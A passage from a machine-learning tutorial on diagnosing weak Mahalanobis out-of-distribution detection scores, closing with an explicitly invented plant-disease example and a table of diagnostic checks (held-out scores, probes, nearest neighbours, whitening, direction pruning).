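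7. Compare the result with a nearest-neighbour score, on the original embeddings and on whitened ones. If neighbours work only on the original embeddings, whitening is hiding the shift. If they work on both, the Gaussian shape is the likely problem. If they fail on both while the probe succeeds, the remaining suspects are dilution, a smaller OOD spread, a leak, or known data from the wrong scene or task.

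### An invented case

Suppose a network identifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves. Its embeddings have 1,000 dimensions, and we fit the Mahalanobis score to 2,000 of them. On photographs of a disease that the network has never seen, the AUROC is only 0.61. The checks give these results:

| Check | Needs OOD examples | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted and held-out ID scores | No | Averages of 1,000 and 2,000 | The gap that d/n = 0.5 predicts |
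| d/n and condition number | No | 0.5 and 1,500 | Some estimation error, no rounding problem |
| Correlation with length | No | 0.1 | Length is an unlikely cause |
| No-shift control | No | AUROC 0.49 | No sign of an error in the evaluation |
| Linear probe | Yes | AUROC 0.99 | The embedding contains the difference |
| Strongest 50 directions | Yes | AUROC 0.92 | The other 950 directions do harm |
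| Nearest neighbours | Yes | AUROC 0.89, or 0.60 after whitening | Whitening hides the shift |

A search of the fitting data confirms that the disease isn't there, so a leak didn't cause the weak Mahalanobis score, although a leak could also produce a weak score alongside a nearly perfect probe. The nearest-neighbour score on the original embeddings, 0.89, is also too high for a leak. If photographs of the disease were among the fitted data, new ones would probably lie close to them and get low scores.

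The remaining possible causes are estimation error and dilution. Refitting the score to 1,500 photographs lowers its AUROC from 0.61 to 0.59, as the formula with √(1 − d/n) predicts. The same formula gives 0.65 for unlimited data, so collecting more photographs could raise the AUROC by only about 0.04. Keeping 50 directions raises it by 0.31, so dilution is the main cause.

We chose those 50 directions using photographs of one unfamiliar disease, so they may not suit another disease or a new camera. We should test the shortened score on both before relying on it.
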